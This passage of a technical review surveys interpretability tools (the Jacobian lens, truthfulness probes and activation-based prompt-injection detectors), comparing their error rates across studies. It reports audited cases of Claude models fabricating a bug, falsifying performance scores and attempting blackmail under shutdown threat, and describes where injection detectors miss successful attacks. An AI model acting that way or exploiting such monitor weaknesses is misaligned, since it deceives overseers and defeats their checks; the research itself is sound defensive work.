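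Gurnee and colleagues say that recognising the injection led the model to leave the results out. That is plausible, but they report no swap or ablation for this transcript. Opus 4.5 might have ignored the results for another reason, and "injection" might only have accompanied that decision. One could test this by removing those word directions while the model reads the results, over many runs, and checking whether it starts repeating the allegations.

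They did run such an experiment on a different scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and finds evidence of an executive's affair and of that executive's plan to shut the model down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout. When they removed a set of related directions, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggests a simpler explanation for part of this. The edit may just stop the model from writing words like "test", and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test will then behave differently. "Fake" was in the removed set and also in the injection readout, so an edit intended to make safety tests more realistic might also make a model more likely to be fooled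 by planted text.

A single transcript can show that a usable signal exists even when the reply gives no sign of it. Anyone who had seen the word list would have known to check those search results. Nanda was "very impressed" because it had not occurred to him on first reading that the model saw an injection. But one case can't show how often "injection" appears over harmless search results, or how often it is missing when the attack is real. It also doesn't show that acting on the word would have improved the reply. Blocking the search results would have removed the allegations, but it might not have stopped Opus 4.5 from inventing its own news.

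Two readings from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 concern fabrication more directly. In one run, the model was asked to find a bug in a codebase, failed, and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception. In another run, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In both runs, the model had just decided to fabricate something, so the lens had an intention to detect. A model that guesses a birthday may have no such intention, so these cases give little reason to expect "fake" to appear when a model guesses.

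### The lamp that wasn't there

LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, gives a better example of ordinary hallucination. The LessWrong post *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* describes a test from July 2026 in which the model was asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 pictures without one. It said yes all 39 times. It also said yes for every picture with a lamp, so its answers didn't show whether a lamp was there.

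The author then applied the lens at the roughly 576 positions that hold the image and ranked words among the 32,000 in the vocabulary. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. "Lamp", which was absent from the picture but mentioned in the question, had a median rank of 111, and absent objects that the question hadn't mentioned had a median rank of 430. So mentioning an absent object made it more readable through the lens, but still much less readable than objects in the picture.

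At the position where the model chose its answer, this difference had almost vanished. The lean towards "yes" followed nearly the same curve whether or not the object was there, beginning around layer 13 and peaking around layer 20. Yet the model could use the evidence, since it got 77 of 78 answers right (counting "Dalmatian" as a dog) when asked "a lamp or a dog?" about the same pictures, with the options in both orders.

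The ranks indicate that the image positions in LLaVA carried much less evidence for a lamp than for the objects that were there. This doesn't establish that LLaVA knew the lamp was absent, and the model may never have represented the absence as such. Even so, the relevant evidence was available and the model didn't use it, so an internal method has some hope of fixing this kind of hallucination.

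A gate could override "yes" when the object's rank is poor, but the author reports no test of one, and we can't tell from the median ranks of 16 and 111 how much the two groups overlap. For this model, a gate would also have to outperform rephrasing the question as a choice, which already works almost perfectly. A plain logit lens separated present from absent objects as well as the Jacobian lens did, so the Jacobian lens wasn't needed.

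### Steering with the word directions

The lens gives each word a direction, which can also be used as a steering vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested these vectors in 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's direction about halfway through the network made that word score highest among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the 300 words tested. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of the words at that depth and 98.7% at 73% depth.

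Side effects were partly predictable too. If two words' directions overlap, pushing one should raise the other. The predicted and measured shifts in the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the words were shuffled.

These numbers are impressive, but the task is easy. The lens constructs each direction to make one word more likely, so success here mainly confirms that the approximation works at that steering strength. The lens has no single-word direction for the rule "decline when you don't have the fact". Steering toward "unknown" on every question has the same limits as steering with any other fixed vector.

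The LLaVA experiments show how swapping concepts can go wrong. Replacing "dog" with "cat" at the input positions, at somewhat more than full strength, made the model describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots, so the edit changed the animal but kept the details. Replacing "car" with "plane" produced "plane in the sky with a white car in front of it", though the photo showed a parked car and no sky of that kind. An edit meant to change one object had added a second hallucination. When the "cat" edit was applied to the words the model was writing instead of to the input, the model wrote "cat cat cat".

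Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for editing than for reading. A word direction only approximates the model's own direction for a concept, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind. Pushing harder in the negative direction compensates for this but also amplifies the vector's error.

### What the lens leaves out

The lens has one direction per token, but many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", which a reader has to put together. The list also leaves out how concepts relate. Recognizing an injection depends on knowing whose instruction it was, and "email", "owner" and "instruction" might all appear in the list without showing this.

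Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for phrases, which they think need work. Nanda and two collaborators found a partial workaround in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each hold more meaning. Tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, and steering against them made the model worse at working out the context. A marker of confusion would be useful for preventing guesses, but these results are preliminary and concern unclear sentences rather than unknown facts. The tokens also appeared fairly often in ordinary chats.

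Natural language autoencoders avoid the single-token limit by describing an activation in free text, so they can express relations and longer phrases. They are trained to produce descriptions with enough information to rebuild the activation. But they need much more compute than the lens, and their descriptions can include details that the activation doesn't contain, which is a drawback when studying hallucination.

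The lens also leaves a gap in the first third of the network, where its readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these early layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or contain them in a form the lens can't read. They offer some independent evidence that the network's processing changes where the readouts become clear. When they fed Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two country names, early activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend, while activations from about 38% of the way through the network settled near one country or the other.

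axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports an objection from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who found no clear division into early, middle and late bands when applying Anthropic's code to open models. Hoel also points out that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues concede. Their reply is in the measurements: removing a Jacobian lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens direction for the same word, on questions that needed a middle step. Nanda also reproduced findings from the paper on Qwen 3.6 27B, although for some prompts there, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer worked about equally well. For control, the dispute over bands matters less than it sounds. A developer can choose a layer by testing it, but shouldn't assume that the layer range from Claude carries over.

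### Which directions the lens favours

Averaging, as the "Paris" example showed, can hide a strong effect. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out exactly what it prefers. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the averaged effect is a product of three numbers:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small push along $v$ has on the last layer. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady that effect is from one later token to the next, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ measures how similar it is across contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. A push whose effect is $+2$ in half of all contexts and $-2$ in the rest has $a = 2$ but $\rho_c = 0$, so its product is zero and it ranks below a push with a steady effect of 1.

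In four open models, the leading directions of the averaged matrix scored higher than random directions on all three measures. The result also explains how the J-space can matter so much while accounting for so little variance, because none of the three measures depends on how much activations vary along $v$. The test used one dataset and one layer per model, and analysed the matrix's leading directions rather than the sparse word combinations that define the J-space.

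The theory suggests that the lens should be good at finding an assessment such as "this page is fake", which stays relevant over many tokens and means much the same everywhere. Authority may be harder to find, because a direction that carries a request may have different effects depending on who sent the request, and averaging would then shrink the direction. If so, the lens would find suspicion more easily than the decision to obey. I inferred this from the formula, and nobody has tested it on injections.

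### False alarms

Reading the lens takes little compute, but the top ten words at 25 layers for each token of a 1,000-token web page make 250,000 entries. In a list that long, "fake" or "fraud" may appear by chance, and a person who already suspects an attack will notice it. Nanda therefore rates the lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and asks for data on its false positives.

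A reader of the review tested the lens on a Qwen2.5-7B model that silently followed hints, with labels for when it had done so. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, against 0.690 for a baseline that only weighted the words in the transcript. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader counts as chance. If these scores are AUROCs, I'm less sure, because the interval of 0.532 to 0.659 excludes 0.5. Hint-following is not injection, so the rate for injection has to come from tests on labelled attacks and clean text, but any internal detector should have to beat a word counter.

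## Detection studies: can hallucination be read from activations?

Detection studies measure error rates, which a single lens reading can't provide, by running a probe on hundreds or thousands of labelled answers. Some report AUROCs above 0.9, though part of that performance can come from shortcuts in the datasets.

### How a detection study works

Most studies follow the same steps. Researchers give a model a set of questions and collect its answers. They label each answer true or false by comparing it with a reference answer, asking a stronger model to judge it, or checking it by hand. They then run each question and answer through the model and record an activation $h$, usually at the last token or averaged over the answer. On part of the data they fit a probe, often

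$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for false answers and low for true ones. Finally, researchers compute the AUROC on questions the probe has not seen.

The source of the answers matters a great deal. In some studies the model writes its own answers, while in others it reads prepared true and false answers, which may differ in wording as well as truth. The held-out questions usually come from the same dataset as the training questions, so a quirk of the dataset that helps the probe in training also helps it in the test.

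Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, one of the first truthfulness probes, in 2023. Burns and colleagues' Contrast-Consistent Search needed no labels and looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025), critics later found that negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance, and that Contrast-Consistent Search had identified a direction for negation.

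*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) studied the easier problem of predicting whether the model knows the answer at all. It labelled a question "known" if all of several sampled answers were right and "unknown" if all were wrong. Linear probes predicted these labels accurately from the middle layers onwards. But the labels leave out questions the model gets right only some of the time, which are probably the hardest to classify.

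### Catching invented names as the model writes them

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labelled entities such as names, dates and citations rather than whole answers, because a long answer can mix true and false claims. They had models write detailed answers to thousands of factual prompts, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check each entity.

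These labels are noisy, so even a perfect probe would appear to make mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeller found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The probe reads an activation about 95% of the way through the network and scores every token as the model writes it. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training gradually shifts towards grading only that highest score, because a phrase like "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits.

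On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Using LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's weights, raised this to 0.90. Unlike the linear probe, the adapters can also change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend penalising such changes during training.

With the threshold set to flag 10% of the supported entities, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 40 supported entities and 10 invented ones, it would catch about seven of the invented ones and wrongly flag four of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

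### Making errors easier to read

That study's main probes used about 25,000 labelled samples. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) used 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other datasets. Its method, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, changes the model's activations so that those for true and false answers are farther apart.

Once the model has finished its answer, the software adds a learned vector $v$ to the activations at one layer, $h' = h + \lambda v$, and lets the later layers process the result. It takes the last token's final activation, scales it to length 1 to get $r$, and compares it with two learned directions, $\mu_T$ for true answers and $\mu_F$ for false ones:

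$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{e^{\kappa \mu_T^\top r}}{e^{\kappa \mu_T^\top r} + e^{\kappa \mu_F^\top r}}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score responds to the difference between the two dot products. If $\kappa = 10$ and the dot products are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.88. Although this is technically steering, the edit happens after the answer is generated, so the vector can't make the answer truer.

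After training on the labelled examples, the method assigns labels to unlabelled answers, keeps the 128 with the most confident labels, and trains again. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Park and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.782 for SAPLMA trained on the full set of labels. With all the data labelled, their method's score rose only to 0.855. A vector trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.798 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.840 of a vector trained on TriviaQA itself.

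SAPLMA's result shows that the unaltered activations already carried much of the signal, so the method's main benefit is that it needs fewer labels. That benefit is a little overstated, since the researchers used another 100 question-answer pairs for validation. They also counted an answer as true when its text was similar enough to a reference, although they report that the method still worked with GPT-4o as the grader.

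Beaglehole and colleagues use nonlinear predictors to find directions in the activations at every layer. They measure the activations along these directions, combine the measurements from all layers, and train a final predictor on them. In their February 2025 preprint, this method reached 93.8% accuracy on the HaluEval dataset with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o scored 65.2% when asked to judge the same material. Using linear regression throughout gave 92.9%, so the nonlinear predictors added little.

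On FAVA, where the task is to say whether a passage contains any hallucination, the lead almost disappeared. The method scored 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%, a difference well within the reported error. *Science* published a later version of the work in February 2026. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that this version covered 512 concepts, and that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude.

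### Repeated sampling as a baseline

A model that is guessing often gives different answers when asked again, and anyone can check this without seeing an activation. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$. If ten requests for a birthday all return the same date, $H$ is 0. If five return one date, three another and two a third, $H$ is about 1.03. SelfCheckGPT is a related method that looks for contradictions between the answer and other samples.

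*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors, including SelfCheckGPT with ten extra samples per question, on six datasets. The table compares sampling with a simple supervised probe in three of the studies, using each study's best sampling method that needs no activations.

| Test and model | Study | Sampling AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, Llama-3.3-70B | Obeso and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.87 |
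| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | Obeso and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | Park and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | Park and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| HaluBench, Llama-3.3-70B | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Sampling does nearly as well as probes on short trivia questions. In the second row's test, the model's uncertainty about each next token in a single run, which takes even less compute to measure than sampling, scored 0.94 and beat the linear probe. Probes have a clearer lead on long answers and misconceptions. They also take much less compute than sampling, since they need only one answer. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, by Han, Band and colleagues, found single-sample probes comparable to compute-intensive multi-sample methods, a more modest result than some rows of the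 table suggest.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the probes learn from labelled errors and the sampling methods don't. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's HaluBench results help separate the benefit of labels from the benefit of activations. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no labels, scored 0.56. A classifier trained with labels on statistics of those log-probabilities scored 0.76, and probes trained with labels on activations scored 0.91. So labels account for a good part of the lead, and activations seem to add something. Detectors that use activations without labels mostly did poorly, at 0.50 to 0.68.

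### What the probe may be reading

Detectors may be responding to the type of task rather than to hallucination. RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, includes question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into prose. In answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, 86% of the data-to-prose outputs contained hallucinations, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data-to-prose output and nothing else. It scored an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.70 and slightly below the 0.73 of ReDeEP, a leading detector. A linear probe also identified the task perfectly from the activations. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's scores fell to between 0.40 and 0.64.

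Another confound is the wording of the answers. HaluEval supplies ready-made true and false answers. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes scored 0.96 on these but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of question. This makes the 93.8% accuracy on HaluEval much less impressive. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only baseline scored 0.98 on HaluEval, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the baseline compares answers with the reference answer, which a detector in use wouldn't have.

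A probe may also detect whether the subject is familiar to the model rather than whether the claim is true. Such a probe would flag an obscure person's correct birthday and miss a false claim that a famous author wrote someone else's famous book. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to catch errors like this false claim, in which the names are real but the relation between them is wrong.

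The model's confidence in its wording, measured by average log-probability, barely distinguished true answers from false ones. The AUROC was 0.51 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth, so the model wrote many errors as confidently as truths. Probes still reached about 0.75 on TruthfulQA, which means they used information other than this confidence.

Obeso and colleagues also tested each model's probe on text that other models had written. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. A probe that works on another model's text can't depend on the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote it. It may instead measure how well a claim fits the detecting model's knowledge, which would explain why larger models made better detectors. This is useful for monitoring, but it also means that the probe may be responding to an error already in the text rather than to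 anything that led to it.

### Do the probes transfer?

Training on one dataset and testing on another removes many of these shortcuts. The results differ roughly by type of hallucination. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on medical questions it had not trained on and 0.86 on mathematics problems, which gave it no invented entities to detect. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another document-based dataset, overall scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.55.

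RAGTruth is difficult even without a change of dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their own results include 0.78 for a method that compares activations across ten samples. Dubanowska and colleagues got 0.64 to 0.69 with logistic regression within single tasks. Either way, probes are better at finding claims that are false about the world than claims that a supplied document doesn't support, so a probe tested only on trivia shouldn't be trusted to check summaries.

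Detection can also depend on language. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models on TruthfulQA in English and Arabic, and on HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. Its detector uses changes in activations and attention between layers, along with token probabilities. GPT-4o supplied the labels. Detectors trained and tested in English scored between 0.67 and 0.83. When the English-trained detectors were tested in Arabic, those for Phi-4-mini and Aya scored 0.78 and 0.73, but those for the Arabic-focused models ALLaM and SILMA scored 0.51 and 0.43. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank true answers as more suspect than false ones.

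Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals transfer for most models, which is probably a little generous. For tests across languages, they rescaled each feature using the whole test set, so a developer would need a batch of answers in the new language before checking the first one. HalluScore also contains very few true answers. Aya's F1 score on it, which combines precision and recall, was 97.00 in every run. A detector would get exactly that score by flagging all 206 test answers if 194 were false. If that was the split, Aya's best transfer result, an AUROC of 0.86 on HalluScore, depends on 12 true answers.

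### Falsehoods the model has learned as facts

If the training text repeats a wrong date for a battle hundreds of times and never gives the right one, the model stores and recalls the wrong date as it would any fact. It has learned one date and no conflicting one, so its activations needn't differ from those behind a true answer. If the two kinds of recall produce the same distribution of activations, no probe can separate them, however many labels it trains on.

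In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided hallucinations into those driven by associations learned in training and those with no such basis. They found that the first kind resembles factual recall internally, and concluded that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its output is true.

Sampling has the same weakness, since a model that has learned the wrong date will repeat it in every sample. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, a detector that treated variation in activations across samples as a sign of error scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Reversing its verdicts would have given 0.73. They attribute the low score to activations varying little when the model confidently repeats a myth, which led the detector to rank myths as more likely to be correct than true answers.

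Despite this argument, supervised probes do fairly well on TruthfulQA. Its myths are famous, so the training text probably includes many corrections of them. The model may have stored both the myth and the correction, and a probe could detect the difference. Some of the score could also come from wording. Neither would help a probe detect an error that nobody corrected in the training text.

A probe can have a good overall AUROC despite this blind spot. Suppose 70% of a model's errors are guesses, which the probe separates from true answers with an AUROC of 0.95, and 30% are learned falsehoods, on which its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The overall AUROC is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.815$. Studies would be more informative if they reported AUROC separately for the two kinds of error.

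### From a readable answer to a correct one

Sometimes the right answer is present inside the model, but a wrong one scores higher. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such cases at the first token of the answer. They gave eight models 500 factual questions each and examined the failures, in which another word outscored the right one. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type.

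Three methods of reading the activations found the right answer in 23–42%, 33–43% and 27–31% of failures, respectively. A control probe trained on random labels found it in 10–15%, about the same as guessing among nine options. So the signal is real, but all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures. The test also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used as a detector.

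Whether the model writes the right token depends on the margin $M = z_a - z_b$, where $z_a$ is the right token's final score and $z_b$ is its strongest rival's. An answer can be readable in the middle layers and still have a negative margin at the end. The prompt's phrasing can determine which token scores higher. When Ruscio and Thompson copied activations from a phrasing that had worked into one that had failed, the right first token scored highest in 56–89% of cases. Copying activations from a different question had this effect in at most 12% of cases. These tests used only 18 to 45 pairs per model.

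A high AUROC is not evidence of control, because a probe can detect every invented name in an answer without removing any of them. Xun's results showed that a direction that detects well may steer badly, so steering along probe directions needs its own experiments, as do systems that decline to answer when a probe's score is high.

Ruscio and Thompson tried an edit that relied on knowing the right answer. They raised that answer's support in the final activation to the level typical of the model's successes. The right first token then became the model's top choice in 83–92% of failures, and readable answers were no easier to recover than unreadable ones. But the model completed the full answer correctly in only 31–38% of the failures. Some of the recovered first tokens also begin other names, so a correct first token can still lead to the wrong name.

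## Detection studies: can prompt injection be read from activations?

A hallucination probe only has to predict whether an answer is wrong, but a prompt injection detector could predict whether an attack is present, whether the model recognizes it, or whether the model obeys it. These can occur separately. Suppose a model reads three emails. It recognizes and ignores a crude attack in the first, obeys a subtle attack in the second without recognizing it, and finds a harmless recipe in the third. A perfect presence detector would flag the first two emails, a recognition detector only the first, and a compliance detector only the second.

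An injected instruction causes harm when the model follows it, but its presence is easier to label because researchers know where they planted it. Researchers have therefore trained several detectors to recognize whether an injected instruction is present, and a high score on that task doesn't guarantee that the detectors catch the attacks that work.

### Signals of an instruction

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *PIShield* on the idea that ordinary data, such as the text of an email, rarely contains an instruction, while injected data always does. Their detector runs the data through a model without the user's request and takes the residual stream at the last token, where the model has gathered information from all earlier tokens. A logistic regression turns that activation into the probability of an injection. They trained it on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction,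 tried every layer, and kept the one that did best on held-out examples.

In the PIShield paper's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks on average. It missed at most 2% of attacks optimised with full access to the model and the classifier. The optimisation ran for only 100 steps, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions in the data, such as a colleague's emailed request for a signed contract. The detector's input doesn't include the user's request, so it may flag the email even when the user asked the assistant to deal with it.

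Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied agents, which call tools over many turns. Their linear probe reads the residual stream just before the model starts each turn. They label a turn positive for "exposure" if the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it.

One study built 92 settings from AgentDojo by combining system prompts, task suites and attack types. It trained probes on 8 settings and tested them on 16 in which all three elements were new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The probe scores are slightly inflated because the study reports the layer that did best on the same test set.

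The probe for Qwen3-8B also scored 0.965 on a mix of two other benchmarks. On transcripts from other models, it did about as well as those models' own probes. A developer who can't access a closed model's activations could therefore run a small open model alongside it as a detector.

### Signals of a broken rule

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, look for a conflict between a request and the rules in an agent's system prompt. For an assistant that may only discuss recipes, they wrote 30 pairs of requests, one off-topic and one allowed. At each layer they subtracted the average activation of the allowed requests from that of the off-topic ones, which gives a policy-violation direction $v_\ell$. The score of a new input at layer $\ell$ is

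$$s_\ell = \frac{h_\ell^\top v_\ell}{\|v_\ell\|}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at the last token. They keep the layers that separate the pairs at least as well as the final layer does, combine the scores from those layers, and flag the input if the total passes a threshold.

On three models, PVDetector missed under 1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 2.7% of allowed requests. The attacks lowered the scores of off-topic requests, but not to the level of allowed ones.

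In these tests, though, the attacker is the user, who adds text to an off-topic request to get around the rule, so the tests don't cover instructions that arrive in a tool result. A detector could also do well in the main test just by detecting that a request isn't about food. A stricter test used a factory monitoring agent that could read data but not change it. In that test, PVDetector missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 3.67% of allowed requests.

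The directions don't always carry over between agents. When Wang and colleagues used the trip planner's direction for the recipe assistant on a Llama model, the detector missed 26.67% of one type of attack. This is a bad sign for detecting indirect injection, because an injected instruction conflicts with the user's request, which changes each time, rather than with a fixed system prompt.

### Signals of influence

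A layer contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that under attack, some heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. For each head, they add up the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the user's instruction. They keep the head if

$$\mu_N - \mu_A - 4(\sigma_N + \sigma_A) > 0$$

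where $\mu_N$ and $\mu_A$ are the average totals on normal and attacked prompts, and $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_A$ are the standard deviations.

Suppose a head gives the instruction an average weight of 0.6 on normal prompts and 0.2 on attacked ones. If both standard deviations are 0.04, the formula gives $0.4 - 0.32 = 0.08$ and the head qualifies. If both are 0.06, it gives $0.4 - 0.48 = -0.08$ and the head doesn't qualify. For each prompt, the detector averages the instruction's weight over the selected heads and flags the prompt if the average is low.

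Hung and colleagues selected attention heads using 30 random sentences, with and without a crude injection. In Llama 3, they kept about 0.3% of the heads. Detection AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 across five models and two datasets. The types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the user's instruction, which suggests that the score reflects how strongly an attack influences the model as well as whether one is present.

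*Attention Tracker* describes its method as training-free. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) objects that the method needs labelled examples to choose the attention heads and assumes that attacks always move attention away from the user's instruction. An injection that asks for a wrong answer to the user's own question might not shift attention in this way.

Long documents can cause false positives. In tests by Zou and colleagues, Attention Tracker flagged 99% of the clean texts in one set of long documents and 98% in another. An attention head's weights sum to one, so a long document can reduce the instruction's share of attention even without an attack. Hung and colleagues had found that length made little difference, perhaps because their texts were shorter.

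Role probes give another measure of influence. Ye and colleagues trained such probes on identical text in different role tags. When they put user messages from 200 real conversations in tool tags, the probes still assigned the user role an average probability of 76–88% in four models.

They then ran 1,000 attacks on an agent, all with the same command but different surrounding text. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command had the lowest user-role probability, and 70% of the time in the group where it had the highest. Since the command never changed, its content can't explain the difference. But the surrounding text might have affected the probe and the agent separately.

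Ye and colleagues suggest, but leave to future work, a detector that flags text whose measured role differs from its tag. In their own results, however, the user messages that kept their high scores in tool tags were mostly ordinary conversation, so the detector might flag a friendly email from a colleague as well as an attack.

### Five detectors on the same prompts

Results for the same detector can differ widely between papers. Attention Tracker missed an average of 55% of attacks in Zou and colleagues' comparison, but at most 5.33% of any attack type on Llama-3.1-8B in Wang and colleagues' comparison. In both comparisons, the paper's own method performed best overall.

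In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Sarthak Gupta and Priyanka Tembey of Operant AI compared five methods on the same prompts. They tested two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, each on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign controls. Every prompt consisted of a trusted task followed by external content.

They also recorded whether each attack worked. Another language model judged every response twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially did what the injected text asked, so quoting or refusing the instruction didn't count. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. None of the detectors was trained on these labels.

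The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the same benign controls.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

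On both models, PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at catching failed attacks than successful ones, while the other three were better at catching successful attacks.

Gupta and Tembey measured error rates for the lens, which the single case of the fake search results couldn't provide. They trained a logistic regression detector on features such as how highly "fake", "injection", "fraud" and related words ranked in the lens's readouts. On Gemma, the detector did no better than chance on successful attacks, so these words gave no useful warning when the model followed the injected instructions. Most of the words describe attacks rather than what the model plans to do, so the test doesn't show whether the lens could detect a decision to follow those instructions.

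Gupta and Tembey suggest that recognising an attack helps a model reject it. If so, strong signs of recognition would accompany failed attacks. A simpler explanation is that blatant attacks are easier both to detect and to refuse. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in wording, length, source or attack type might explain some of the pattern. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare attacks with closely matched wording, or edit the recognition signal and measure how often the model then obeys the attack.

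The split also makes a single overall score hard to interpret. PIShield's overall AUROC on Qwen was 0.793, with 40% of the attacks succeeding. If the scores within each group had stayed the same, it would have been about 0.87 with only 10% succeeding and 0.64 with all of them succeeding. A benchmark full of old attacks that no longer work on current models therefore makes this kind of detector look better than it is. Catching failed attacks can still tell a developer that someone is attempting an attack, but it mostly blocks text that would have done no harm.

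These numbers don't rank the original methods, because Gupta and Tembey adapted them rather than strictly reproducing them. PIShield normally reads only the external data, but here it read the whole prompt, which contains an instruction even in benign cases. That probably made injections harder to detect. Gupta and Tembey trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo's multi-turn runs, then applied it to single prompts. The role probe measured how much the external text resembled a system message, not a user message. The lens detector used some readouts from the first 20 tokens of the response, so it couldn't have stopped the model before the response began.

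To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions, all made with one rewriting recipe. These account for 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen but 234 of the 569 (41%) on Gemma. A detector that happened to respond to that recipe would look good at catching successful attacks on Gemma. Attention Tracker's lead on Qwen, where few successful attacks came from the recipe, is therefore the more convincing result.

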